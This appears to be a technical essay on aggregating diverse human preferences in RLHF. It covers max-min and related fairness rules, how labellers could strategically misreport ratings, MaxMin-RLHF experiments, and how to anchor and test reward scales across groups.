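Zero-to-one scaling defeats this lie, since a common factor cancels, but Ben can still lie about the compromise. His scaled values are 0, 0.4 and 1, and Ana's are 1, 0.5 and 0. If he reports B as worthless, every response leaves someone at 0. Leximin then looks at the better-off person and ranks A and C equal, ahead of B. A coin toss between A and C is worth 2.25 to Ben on average, slightly more than the 2 he gets from B. He can't do better, because C leaves Ana at 0 whatever he reports. (If the developer allows random choices, leximin tosses that coin even when both people are honest, so the lie gains Ben nothing.)

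Multiplying all of one person's ratings by the same number doesn't change the Nash product rule's choice either, but a small lie about the compromise, B, can. With honest ratings, the products are 3 for A, 4 for B and 3.5 for C, so the rule picks B. If Ben rates B at 1.7 instead of 2, its product falls to 3.4 and the rule picks C.

People can still sway the result when they give only yes-or-no answers. Aziz, Bogomolnaia and Moulin (2017), in *Fair mixing*, study rules that decide how often each outcome occurs when people say only which outcomes they like. In one example, the first person likes outcomes $a$ and $b$, the second likes only $b$, and the third likes only $c$. Leximin alternates between $b$ and $c$, so everyone is happy half the time. If the first person claims to like only $a$, each outcome occurs a third of the time, and she is happy two thirds of the time. Aziz and his co-authors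 prove that no one gains by lying under leximin if people can't enjoy outcomes they claim to dislike, as when a club bars members from meetings they said they couldn't attend. Under the product rule, people can gain by lying even then. A developer could block the kinds of answer each user called unacceptable, but the assistant would then behave differently for different users.

### One labeller against any number of others

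Park and colleagues show that taking a minimum can let one person get the result they want by misreporting their opinion. In their example, each labeller divides a total of 1 between two answers according to how much they favour each. The rule takes the lowest share each answer receives, then rescales the two shares to add up to 1. One labeller's honest opinion is (0.6, 0.4), and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). If everyone reports honestly, the lowest shares are 0.2 and 0.4, so the result is (1/3, 2/3). If the first labeller reports (13/15, 2/15) instead, the lowest shares become 0.2 and 2/15, and the result is (0.6, 0.4), which matches that labeller's honest opinion.

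The lie would work just as well however many other labellers there were. If the rule instead averaged the opinions of 1,000 labellers, the same person could move the result by at most 0.0004.

### Charging people for their influence

Park and colleagues propose charging people for the harm their reports do to others, an idea from the Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, which economists developed for auctions and public projects. Suppose Ana's and Ben's gains over no answer are in dollars. The mechanism picks C, the response with the highest total. Without Ben, it would have picked A, which is worth $2 more to Ana than C, so Ben pays $2. Ana pays nothing, because C is already best for Ben. If she exaggerated enough to get A, she would gain $2 but pay $2.50 for Ben's loss.

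This version supports the sum rule, not max-min. Park and colleagues adapt it to the shares that labellers give to answers. Let $P_j$ be labeller $j$'s reported opinion and $d(P_j,p)$ its distance from a collective opinion $p$. The rule picks the $\hat p$ with the smallest total distance from all the reports, and labeller $i$ pays

$$c_i=\sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j,\hat p)-\min_{p}\sum_{j\neq i} d(P_j,p),$$

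which is how much further the others end up from the result because $i$ took part. The second term doesn't depend on $i$'s report. Adding the first term to $i$'s own distance from the result gives the total distance for the whole group, so $i$ wants that total to be as small as possible. The rule minimises it if $i$ is honest.

Park and colleagues change the distance measure to obtain a family of rules that runs from averages towards the minimum. The distance becomes infinite at the minimum, so the guarantee covers rules close to the minimum but not the minimum itself. The guarantee also requires people's actual dissatisfaction to follow the chosen distance. A developer who chose a distance for its fairness wouldn't change how much Ben minds a bad result.

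The charges are also based on the assumption that a unit of distance is worth the same amount of money to everyone. If a dollar matters more to Ben than the formula implies, he will move his report towards other people's opinions to reduce his charge, even though this brings a worse result. The mechanism therefore depends on the common unit that the developer lacked. Park and colleagues suggest that a government could impose the charges as taxes, or that a company could adjust labellers' pay. Their experiments test reward models for summaries, not the charges.

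### What honest methods give up

Without payments, the developer can look for a strategyproof method, one under which nobody can gain by lying, whatever the others report. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan et al., 2025) proves that MaxMin-RLHF is not strategyproof. In its example, a compromise is worth 0.5 to both labellers, while another response is worth 0.75 to the first and 0.375 to the second. Max-min picks the compromise. The first labeller cares about only one of the responses' two features. If she answers comparisons as though she disliked the other feature, her fitted value for the compromise falls to 0 and max-min picks the response she prefers.

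Kleine Buening and colleagues also show that when the method of Zhong and colleagues uses the sum rule, one lying labeller can, in the worst case, eliminate almost all the achievable welfare. Suppose every labeller but one strongly prefers one response, and the remaining labeller slightly prefers another, which ends with a limerick. Nobody cares about limericks, but if that labeller pretends to care about them enormously, the rule picks the second response. Zhong and colleagues now state that their guarantees assume people don't answer strategically. According to *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (2026), methods that adjust each worker's weight as data arrive mostly make the same assumption.

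A strategyproof method can do just as badly. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with $k$ labellers, any such method achieves at most $1/k$ of the best possible total in the worst case. Their proof relies on a theorem by Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite, which shows that a strategyproof voting rule with at least three possible winners must always choose the favourite of one particular voter, the dictator. Gibbard's later version, for rules that use chance, also allows lotteries over dictatorships and rules that only ever choose between two fixed options. Suppose each labeller has a different favourite worth 1, everyone's second choice is the same response, worth almost 1, and all other responses are worth almost nothing. The shared second choice gives a total of nearly $k$, but a dictator's favourite gives only about 1. The result is as bad for an egalitarian, since the worst-off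 labeller can't have more than the average.

To avoid this result, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem. They estimate how much weight each labeller gives to each feature of a response, take the median weight for each feature, and choose the policy that does best on those medians, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. If Ben's weight on a feature is above the median, exaggerating it changes nothing, and understating it can only move the median away from what he wants. The possible gain from lying shrinks towards zero as each labeller makes more comparisons. But the proof assumes that a policy can adjust every feature independently, which is implausible for features such as brevity and completeness. The method also aims to maximise average welfare. If 60 people share Ana's weights and 40 share Ben's, the medians are Ana's, so an egalitarian who used this method to prevent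 lying would neglect the 40 people the rule was meant to help.

Another strategyproof option is to pick a person at random for each prompt and give the response that person prefers. Ben's report matters only when he is picked, and an honest report then gets him his favourite. For Ana and Ben, this gives A and C equally often, with average gains of 2 and 2.25, so here ensuring honesty loses nothing compared with B. The method also needs no zero or unit. In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) prove that if everyone's preferences are linear in a fixed set of features, a single model can give each person welfare arbitrarily close to what this lottery gives them.

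They also prove that the loss of total welfare has no limit in the worst case, when a few people care intensely about something that most people mildly oppose. On real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and language-model responses, the loss was limited. That result is encouraging, but it depends on the assumption that people choose equally carefully, because everyone's welfare is measured in units of choice noise. Some of the 2,387 people who judged language-model responses also did worse under the lottery than they would have under a coin toss between responses.

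### When everybody lies

Lies can partly offset one another. *Manipulation of Preferences and Relative Utilitarianism* (Sobel, 1998) studies people who divide several goods by Dhillon and Mertens's rule, which scales each person's values from zero to one and adds them up. Each person may report any utility function that rises with the amount of each good, but never at an increasing rate. Sobel looks for equilibria, in which nobody can gain by changing only their own report.

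In one kind of equilibrium, the goods are divided as they would be if everyone had the same income and bought what they truly preferred at market prices. Under certain conditions, every equilibrium in which nobody randomises leads to such a division. Many people would call it fair, since everyone could have afforded anyone else's share. But it doesn't generally have the highest total of scaled values, which is what the rule was designed to achieve. The result also applies to goods that each person receives separately, so it is little help to a developer who must choose one response for both Ana and Ben.

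### How exposed each anchor is

The table shows how Ben could make himself look worse served under each anchor. These are arguments about incentives, not experimental findings.

| Anchor | Ben's lie | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings of responses | Rate everything except his favourite near the bottom | The end of the scale |
| No answer as the zero | Say that no answer is nearly as good as most responses | The lie looks odd when a response is obviously useful |
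| Two references | Overstate the value of the good one | Very little |
| Calibration items | Rate the items too generously | Other people's ratings of the same items |
| Hypothetical payments | Name small amounts for gains or large ones for losses | Zero for gains, nothing for losses |
| Real payments | The same | The money he loses by bidding dishonestly |

Using two references is risky because one false answer from Ben rescales all his others. In the earlier example, a specialist's answer was worth 4 more to each person than no answer. If Ben claims it is worth 16 more, his anchored gains fall from 0.25, 0.5 and 0.875 to about 0.06, 0.13 and 0.22, and max-min picks C.

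If Ben lowers all his ratings by the same amount, his ratings of the calibration items fall too, and the correction cancels the change. But he can still sway the result by inflating his ratings of the items and leaving his ratings of new responses unchanged. In the earlier example he rated two items 30 and 55, so his rating of 45 for a new response became 0.6. If he rates the items 40 and 90, the same 45 becomes 0.1, and he appears much worse served than Ana, whose score is 0.4. A developer can make this harder by estimating each group's correction from a separate sample of its members, though an organised group could coach both samples.

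Real payments discourage lying only if it costs the rater a lot of money compared with the influence gained. The Becker–DeGroot–Marschak procedure no longer makes an honest bid the best choice if the developer also trains a shared model on the bids. If an answer is worth $6 to Ben and its price is drawn at random from $0 to $15, bidding $1.50 instead of $6 costs him about 68 cents on average. He might gladly pay that to change an assistant he uses every day.

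### When to expect it

To sway the result, Ben needs to care about it, know roughly how the rule works, and have enough influence. Most paid annotators fail at least the first two conditions. They may never use the finished model, and nobody tells them how their answers will affect it, so careless ratings are a more likely problem than strategic ones.

Laboratory experiments suggest that how much people manipulate a vote depends heavily on what they know about the situation. Kube and Puppe (2008), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, found surprisingly little manipulation in elections that used the Borda count, even among people who knew more than others about everyone's preferences. Manipulation rose significantly when these people could also see the others' actual votes. In *Mean versus Median Voting in Multi-Dimensional Budget Allocation Problems* (2021), Puppe and Rollmann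 had people divide a budget between projects. When the rule averaged their proposals and the best strategy was easy to see, people made extreme proposals, as theory predicts. Results under a median rule were mixed. Neither experiment used max-min, but max-min also has a strategy that is easy to see, which is to rate everything except one's favorite option as terrible.

The risk is greatest when a developer invites public input and explains the rule, as fairness seems to require. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) treats annotators as strategic "once they understand the aggregation rule". An organised group can work out the best lie once and send it to all its members. *Users as Annotators* (2025) points out that ordinary users are also hard to check, because developers can't hold them to contracts or give them test questions. It proposes showing users answers from a stronger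 and a weaker model to see which they prefer. That can reveal inattentive users, but a strategic user can pass the test and still exaggerate how bad both answers are.

Making each party a large group limits how much one dishonest member can change the result. If Ben is one of 100 people in a group and lowers his rating from 60 to 0, the group's average falls by only 0.6 points. If 20 members do the same, it falls by 12. Using each group's median would reduce the effect of even 20 false ratings, but it would also ignore any 20 members whom the assistant really does serve badly. We can't tell those two cases apart from the ratings alone, so before giving a group priority because of very low ratings, I would want evidence that is harder to fake, such as how often its members finish their tasks.

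## Train on the worst-off value and test whether the anchor decides the result

Once a developer has chosen a zero and a unit, and trusts the answers used to set them, the next step is to train a policy. MaxMin-RLHF, the best-known max-min method, compares reward levels across groups at only one step, so the anchor matters most there.

### How MaxMin-RLHF works

Chakraborty and colleagues first pooled comparisons from two simulated groups and measured how well a single reward model predicted each group's choices. When the groups had equal numbers of users, the model was right 67 per cent of the time for one group and 70 per cent for the other. When one group had ten times as many users, the model was right 72 per cent of the time for the majority and 42 per cent for the minority, which is worse than guessing.

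So MaxMin-RLHF fits a separate reward model for each group. Developers often don't know which annotators belong together, so the method finds the groups by expectation-maximisation, a procedure that alternates between assigning people to groups and fitting the groups' models. The developer chooses the number of groups beforehand. Each annotator $h$ joins the group whose current model makes their choices most probable,

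$$u(h)=\arg\max_{u}\prod_{(x,y,y')\in D_h}\sigma\big(r_u(x,y)-r_u(x,y')\big),$$

where $D_h$ contains the annotator's comparisons and $y$ is the preferred response in each. The developer then refits each group's model to its members' comparisons, reassigns the annotators, and continues until the groups settle.

This takes more than one comparison per person. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that if each annotator makes only one comparison, a population that is indifferent between two responses looks the same as one split evenly between people with strong opposite preferences. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to recover how common each type of annotator is.

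Once the groups have their models, policy training repeats a short loop. The developer estimates each group's average reward under the current policy $\pi_t$ and finds the lowest:

$$u_{\min}=\arg\min_{u}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,\,y\sim\pi_t}\big[r_u(x,y)\big].$$

A reinforcement-learning update then moves the policy a little towards what that group prefers, with the usual KL penalty, and the loop starts again.

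The unknown constants cause trouble only when the developer looks for this minimum. Grouping the annotators and fitting their models involve only differences within one group's rewards, and adding a constant to a group's rewards doesn't change which way an update for that group moves the policy. But the constants affect which group has the lowest average. The comparisons don't determine the constants, so their values depend on accidents such as the model's initial settings. If Ana's constant happens to be 3 too high, the loop picks Ben every time and ends with the best policy for Ben alone.

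To anchor the method, the developer replaces $r_u$ in this formula with the anchored reward. The updates should also use the anchored reward, because its unit determines how much weight a group's preferences have against the KL penalty. Wang, Gui and colleagues already rescaled the rewards when they ran MaxMin-RLHF as a comparison for MPO, standardising each reward by its mean and standard deviation.

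### What the experiments measured

Chakraborty and colleagues first trained GPT-2, a small language model, to write film reviews. In the simulated preference data, 80 per cent came from a majority that liked positive reviews and 20 per cent from a minority that liked short ones. Ordinary RLHF produced positive reviews that were longer than the minority wanted. MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that were both positive and short. One review can please both groups, so this test is easy and doesn't show whether the method would find the right group if pleasing one meant disappointing the other.

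The larger experiment used Tulu2-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, and three pairs of groups with different preferences. GPT-4 simulated the annotators, with 30 users per group for training and 10 for testing. After four rounds, expectation-maximisation had assigned every user to the right group. GPT-4 then compared the trained models' answers to 50 prompts with the base model's. The table gives the win rates for the two groups in each pair.

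| Training | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5, 60.0 | 54.5, 56.0 | 57.8, 55.6 |
| One reward model, groups equal | 56.0, 52.0 | 53.7, 54.0 | 55.9, 52.6 |
| One reward model, ten to one | 55.1, 45.1 | 54.0, 46.0 | 56.0, 45.0 |

The middle row is a fairer comparison than the more striking bottom row, because MaxMin-RLHF also learned from evenly divided groups. Compared with the middle row, max-min training raised the lower win rate in each pair by 5.5, 0.8 and 2.9 points. All three gains are positive, but each is smaller than the standard error of a win rate measured on 50 prompts, which is about 7 points.

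A win rate against the base model is anchored because it uses that model as a common zero, with both groups at 50 per cent when the new model performs the same as the base model. Chakraborty and colleagues used this zero to judge the trained models but not to choose the worst-off group during training, so training and evaluation can disagree about which group is worst off. Suppose the base model's average raw reward is 5 for Ana and 0 for Ben, and a new policy raises these to 5.2 and 1. Ben is worse off on raw rewards, but Ana has gained less, so an evaluation against the base model would count her as the worse served. A developer who plans to report gains over the base model should also subtract that model's average reward for each group during training, or explain why training and evaluation measure different things.

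### When the minority is small

The result of the film-review experiment depends on the minority's 20 per cent share. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the experiment with smaller minorities and found that MaxMin-RLHF served the minority worse as its share fell. The method brought the minority near parity with the majority only when the minority's share reached about 20 per cent. With smaller minorities, the rule gave priority to a group whose preferences the developer had measured badly.

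The error bound for a group's reward model shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons from that group. In a dataset of fixed size, cutting a group's share from 20 to 1 per cent makes the bound about 4.5 times as large. Mukherjee and colleagues try to reduce the error by learning a set of features from everyone's comparisons and then estimating how each group weighs them. They tested this on film reviews and on school mathematics problems, where the minority mostly wanted answers that proceed by guiding questions. These are the minority's average scores:

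| Minority's share | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| 15% | – | – | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |

Max-min policies trained on the true rewards scored 0.81 on reviews and 0.41 on mathematics. The best scores from learned rewards were well below these. Sharing features helped when the minority was 10 per cent or less, but did slightly worse on mathematics at 15 and 20 per cent. Some of the gap between true and learned rewards may come from anchoring error rather than a shortage of data, because only the true rewards have known constants, but the experiment can't separate the two causes.

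Mukherjee and colleagues state that with shared features, every group's error shrinks as the whole dataset grows. That can't hold for a group that supplied no comparisons, since other people's choices don't show how its members weigh the features. Park and colleagues' corresponding bound for shared features includes a term that depends on how many comparisons each person made.

They also acknowledge that each group's constant is undetermined. Like Zhong and colleagues, they use a linear formula with no separate constant for any group, which sets the same hidden baseline. This makes comparisons between groups well defined but not necessarily correct.

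The same problem undermines a result about how much data max-min needs. According to their theorem, the number of comparisons needed to identify the worst-off group grows with the fourth power of $1/\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is a gap in entropy, so halving the gap multiplies the number by 16. Entropy here measures how evenly a group's own best policy spreads its probability over responses. The proof relies on a lemma that the worst-off group always has the highest entropy. But adding 3 to all of Ana's rewards doesn't change her best policy or its entropy. With three equally likely responses under the reference policy and $\tau=1$, her entropy is 0.83 and Ben's is 0.68. By the lemma Ana is worse off, although after the addition Ben has the lower reward for every response. Requiring linear rewards doesn't rule this out, because the features could be the two people's rewards. High entropy identifies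 the group whose rewards vary least across responses, and its members may be badly served, indifferent or careless.

### A softer minimum

Max-min puts all the weight on one party, so a tiny change in an estimate can redirect training from one group to another. Park and colleagues propose a family of rules that changes more gradually:

$$\mathrm{Agg}_\alpha(r)=\frac{1}{\alpha}\ln\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}e^{\alpha r_i}\Big).$$

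This score approaches the average as $\alpha$ approaches zero and the minimum as $\alpha$ approaches minus infinity. When $\alpha$ is negative, moving reward from a better-off party to a worse-off one raises the score, as long as the transfer doesn't reverse their positions.

Ana's and Ben's gains over no answer are (3, 1) for A, (2, 2) for B and (1, 3.5) for C. C has the highest average. At $\alpha=-1$ the scores are 1.57, 2 and 1.61, so the rule selects B. The choice switches from C to B at about $\alpha=-0.33$. For small changes in the gains, each party's weight is proportional to $e^{\alpha r_i}$, where $r_i$ is that party's gain. At $\alpha=-1$, gains of 2 and 2.1 give the two parties 52 and 48 per cent of the weight, whereas max-min would give all the weight to the party with the gain of 2.

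This makes training steadier, but it still needs an anchor. Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards never changes the choice, but adding a constant $c$ to Ben's alone multiplies his influence by $e^{\alpha c}$. At $\alpha=-1$, the rule still picks B if the error in Ben's zero is between −0.79 and +1, a slightly narrower range than under max-min. The effect of $\alpha$ also depends on the unit of reward, since halving everyone's rewards changes the ranking in the same way as halving $\alpha$. A value of $\alpha$ that suits one developer's scale may be almost utilitarian on another's.

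Park and colleagues combine the rewards for each response before averaging over responses and prompts. As $\alpha$ falls, their objective therefore approaches the average of each response's minimum reward, which requires an anchor that is correct on every prompt. MaxMin-RLHF instead averages first and then takes the minimum.

### A procedure for an anchored run

The developer should choose the parties, the meaning of the scale, the baseline and the aggregation rule before training, because anyone who can see the results can find a baseline that favours the policy they like. The next job is to fit the comparisons and the anchor data together. Let $v_i(x,y)$ be the value of a response to party $i$ on the common scale. One suitable model maximises

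$$\sum_{\text{comparisons}}\ln\sigma\Big(\frac{v_i(x,y)-v_i(x,y')}{s_i}\Big)+\sum_{\text{ratings}}\ln p\big(R\mid a_i+b_i\,v_i(x,y)\big)+\sum_{\text{calibration}}\ln p\big(R\mid a_i+b_i\,w_j\big),$$

where $R$ is a rating, $s_i$ is the spread of the party's choice noise, and $w_j$ is the agreed value of calibration item $j$. The calibration ratings determine the party's shift $a_i$ and stretch $b_i$, with the assumptions described earlier. Given these, ordinary ratings set the level of each party's rewards, and comparisons measure the smaller gaps between responses.

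To estimate the uncertainty in the zeros and units, the developer can resample the raters with replacement, refit the model, and repeat this several hundred times. Each resample should keep all of a rater's answers together, because a strict rater is strict throughout. The developer can also refit with one calibration item left out at a time, since a single bad item can shift a whole party's scale. The developer should save each refit's zero and unit as a pair, because their errors are often correlated.

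The training loop then runs as in MaxMin-RLHF, with anchored values in place of raw rewards. The developer should estimate these values on a large set of prompts and record which party has the lowest value at each step. Wang, Peters and colleagues warn that the rescaling built into algorithms such as GRPO can shift influence towards groups with dominant or more clear-cut preferences. The developer should therefore identify the lowest value before any such rescaling.

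After training, the developer changes the anchor and checks whether a different policy wins. Training a new model for every possible anchor would take far too much compute, so the developer can instead train a few candidate policies that favour the parties to different degrees and measure each party's average raw reward under each one. Applying another zero or unit to these averages and ranking the candidates again takes only arithmetic. The test should also cover other baselines, such as a refusal or the average of a fixed set of responses. Hao and colleagues also allow the long-run value of a whole policy as a baseline, which for an assistant could be how well the reference model does over an entire conversation.

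### Rankings that survive every plausible scale

Economists have a principled way to deal with a scale they know only roughly. Sen (1970), in *Interpersonal Aggregation and Partial Comparability*, observed that economists had assumed people's welfare is either fully comparable or not comparable at all, although many everyday judgements need something in between. In the Nobel lecture *The Possibility of Social Choice*, Sen (1999) gives the example of Nero burning Rome. We can judge that Nero's gain was surely smaller than the total loss of all the other Romans without knowing exactly how his pleasure compares with any one Roman's suffering.

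Sen's method considers every set of units that the evidence allows and keeps only the rankings that hold under all of them. Pivato (2010), in *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, notes that the result is a partial ranking. It leaves some pairs of options undecided but ranks more pairs than the Pareto condition does.

Sen applied the method to weighted sums, and *Social choice with approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being* (Pivato, 2009) extends it to max-min. In this extension, one option is at least as good as another if, for every person under the first option, somebody under the second is definitely no better off than that person.

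Suppose Ana's gains from A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, and Ben's are $k$ times 1, 2 and 3.5, where $k$ is the unknown size of his unit relative to hers. The lowest gains are then

$$A:\ \min(3,k),\qquad B:\ \min(2,2k),\qquad C:\ \min(1,3.5k).$$

When $k$ is below 1, Ben has the lower gain under both A and B, and B gives him twice as much as A. When $k$ is between 1 and 2, B's lowest gain is 2 and A's is $k$. So B beats A whenever $k$ is below 2. B beats C whenever $k$ is above 0.5, because B's lowest gain is then more than 1 and C never gives Ana more than 1. B therefore wins exactly when $k$ is between 0.5 and 2, the range given earlier for errors in Ben's unit. A and C swap ranks at $k=1$.

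| What the developer knows about $k$ | Rankings that always hold | Possible winners |
|---|---|---|
| Between 0.7 and 1.6 | B above A, B above C | B |
| Between 0.4 and 1.6 | B above A | B or C |
| Between 0.4 and 3 | None | A, B or C |

With the range in the first row, the developer can choose B without knowing whose unit is larger. With the range in the second row, they can drop A, and any further research should focus on whether $k$ is below 0.5. If there is no time for that, B is still the safer choice, because it gives the worse-off person at most 0.2 less than C would, while C could give them 1 less than B would.

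Max-min requires a less precise estimate of $k$ here than the sum rule, which picks A when $k$ is below 0.8 and C when $k$ is above it. A developer who knows only that $k$ is between 0.5 and 2 can apply max-min but not the sum rule.

The zero may be uncertain too. If Ben's gains are $k$ times 1, 2 and 3.5 plus an error $c$ in his zero, B wins when

$$k+c<2\qquad\text{and}\qquad 2k+c>1.$$

In other words, A must be worth less to Ben than B is to Ana, and B must be worth more to Ben than C is to Ana. B wins with $k=0.7$ and no error in the zero, and also with $k=1$ and $c=-0.5$. But C wins with $k=0.7$ and $c=-0.5$. Testing the unit and the zero separately would miss this, so the developer should save them as pairs.

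A developer can also use the method when panel members disagree about $k$. If they put it at 0.6, 0.9 and 1.8, all of them should choose B, so the developer doesn't need to average their scales. Pivato requires unanimity because majority rankings can form cycles, but this means one eccentric judge can leave every option undecided, as Greaves and Lederman feared for Adler's rule.

A developer can instead report how often each policy wins across the refits. If the estimate of $k$ is 1, with a 95 per cent interval from about 0.6 to 1.7, B wins in about 99 per cent of draws. This figure accounts for sampling error but not for the chance that the calibration items were worth less to Ben from the start. Pivato distinguishes cases where we are unsure who is better off from cases where there is no fact about who is better off. More data can narrow the range for $k$ only in the first kind of case.

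### Signs of a bad anchor

The log of worst-off parties is the easiest thing to check. Training for the worst-off party usually raises its value until another party is lowest, so if a good compromise exists, the lowest party should keep changing late in training. If Ben is lowest at every step, the policy will depend on his rewards alone, which is the danger that led Wang, Gui and colleagues to normalise their rewards. His zero may be wrong, or he may be badly served whatever the model does, for instance because it handles his language poorly. The developer can calculate how much higher Ben's values would have to be for someone else to be lowest. If that amount is within the uncertainty about his zero, the log is not evidence that he is worse off.

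If the choice flips when the baseline changes, the developer learns which claim the result depends on. If B wins when a refusal is the zero and A wins when the current model is the zero, the developer has to find out whether Ana and Ben are equally well off under either baseline. Data on how often each of them completes their tasks with the current model would help answer this.

Small groups need particular care because their estimates are noisier, and a noisy estimate is more likely to be the lowest. Suppose five groups are equally well served, and the standard error is 0.1 for four of them and 0.5 for the fifth. The fifth will have the lowest estimate about 42 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent if the errors were equal. Some methods make this worse by using a cautious estimate for each group, such as the bottom of its confidence interval, which is lower for groups with little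 data. The uncertainty penalty in Mukherjee and colleagues' training objective is the same for all groups, so it doesn't affect which is lowest. A simple test is to cut the largest group's data to the size of the smallest group's and refit. If the largest group now often looks worst off, the ranking reflects sample size.

The best remedy is to collect more data from the small group. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) studies whose feedback to collect on a limited budget. It shows that maximising the average benefit can leave a subgroup below its minimum even when the budget could meet every subgroup's minimum, and that suitable priority weights can prevent this.

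The developer should also ask people directly which of two users the assistant served worse. Raters could compare pairs of short accounts, each describing a user, a request and what happened next. If the anchored values rank most pairs in the opposite order from the raters, the fault could be in the anchor, the accounts or the raters' sympathy for certain kinds of people. The accounts must not be the ones used for calibration, since the model has already fitted those.

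### What to report

To judge an anchored run, readers need more than the final policy's scores. They need to know who the parties are and how the developer formed them, including the number of groups if an algorithm found them. They also need the exact wording of the anchor questions, what the developer assumed is equal for everyone, and the number of people and comparisons behind each party's estimates. The developer should also report the estimated zeros and units with their uncertainty intervals, the log of which parties were worst off, and the winning policy under each alternative baseline.

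The report should also state the safety rules, because they remove options before aggregation starts. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends stating what the developer has ruled out, who decided it, and whether the restriction suppresses some populations more than others. If a rule against medical advice removes the responses that would have helped Ben most, he may look easy to satisfy only because his best option is missing.

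The most useful item is a table of each party's average raw reward under every candidate policy, including the ones that lost. For Ana and Ben, the table needs only six numbers. A reader who thinks the developer chose the wrong zero or unit can substitute another and see which policy wins.
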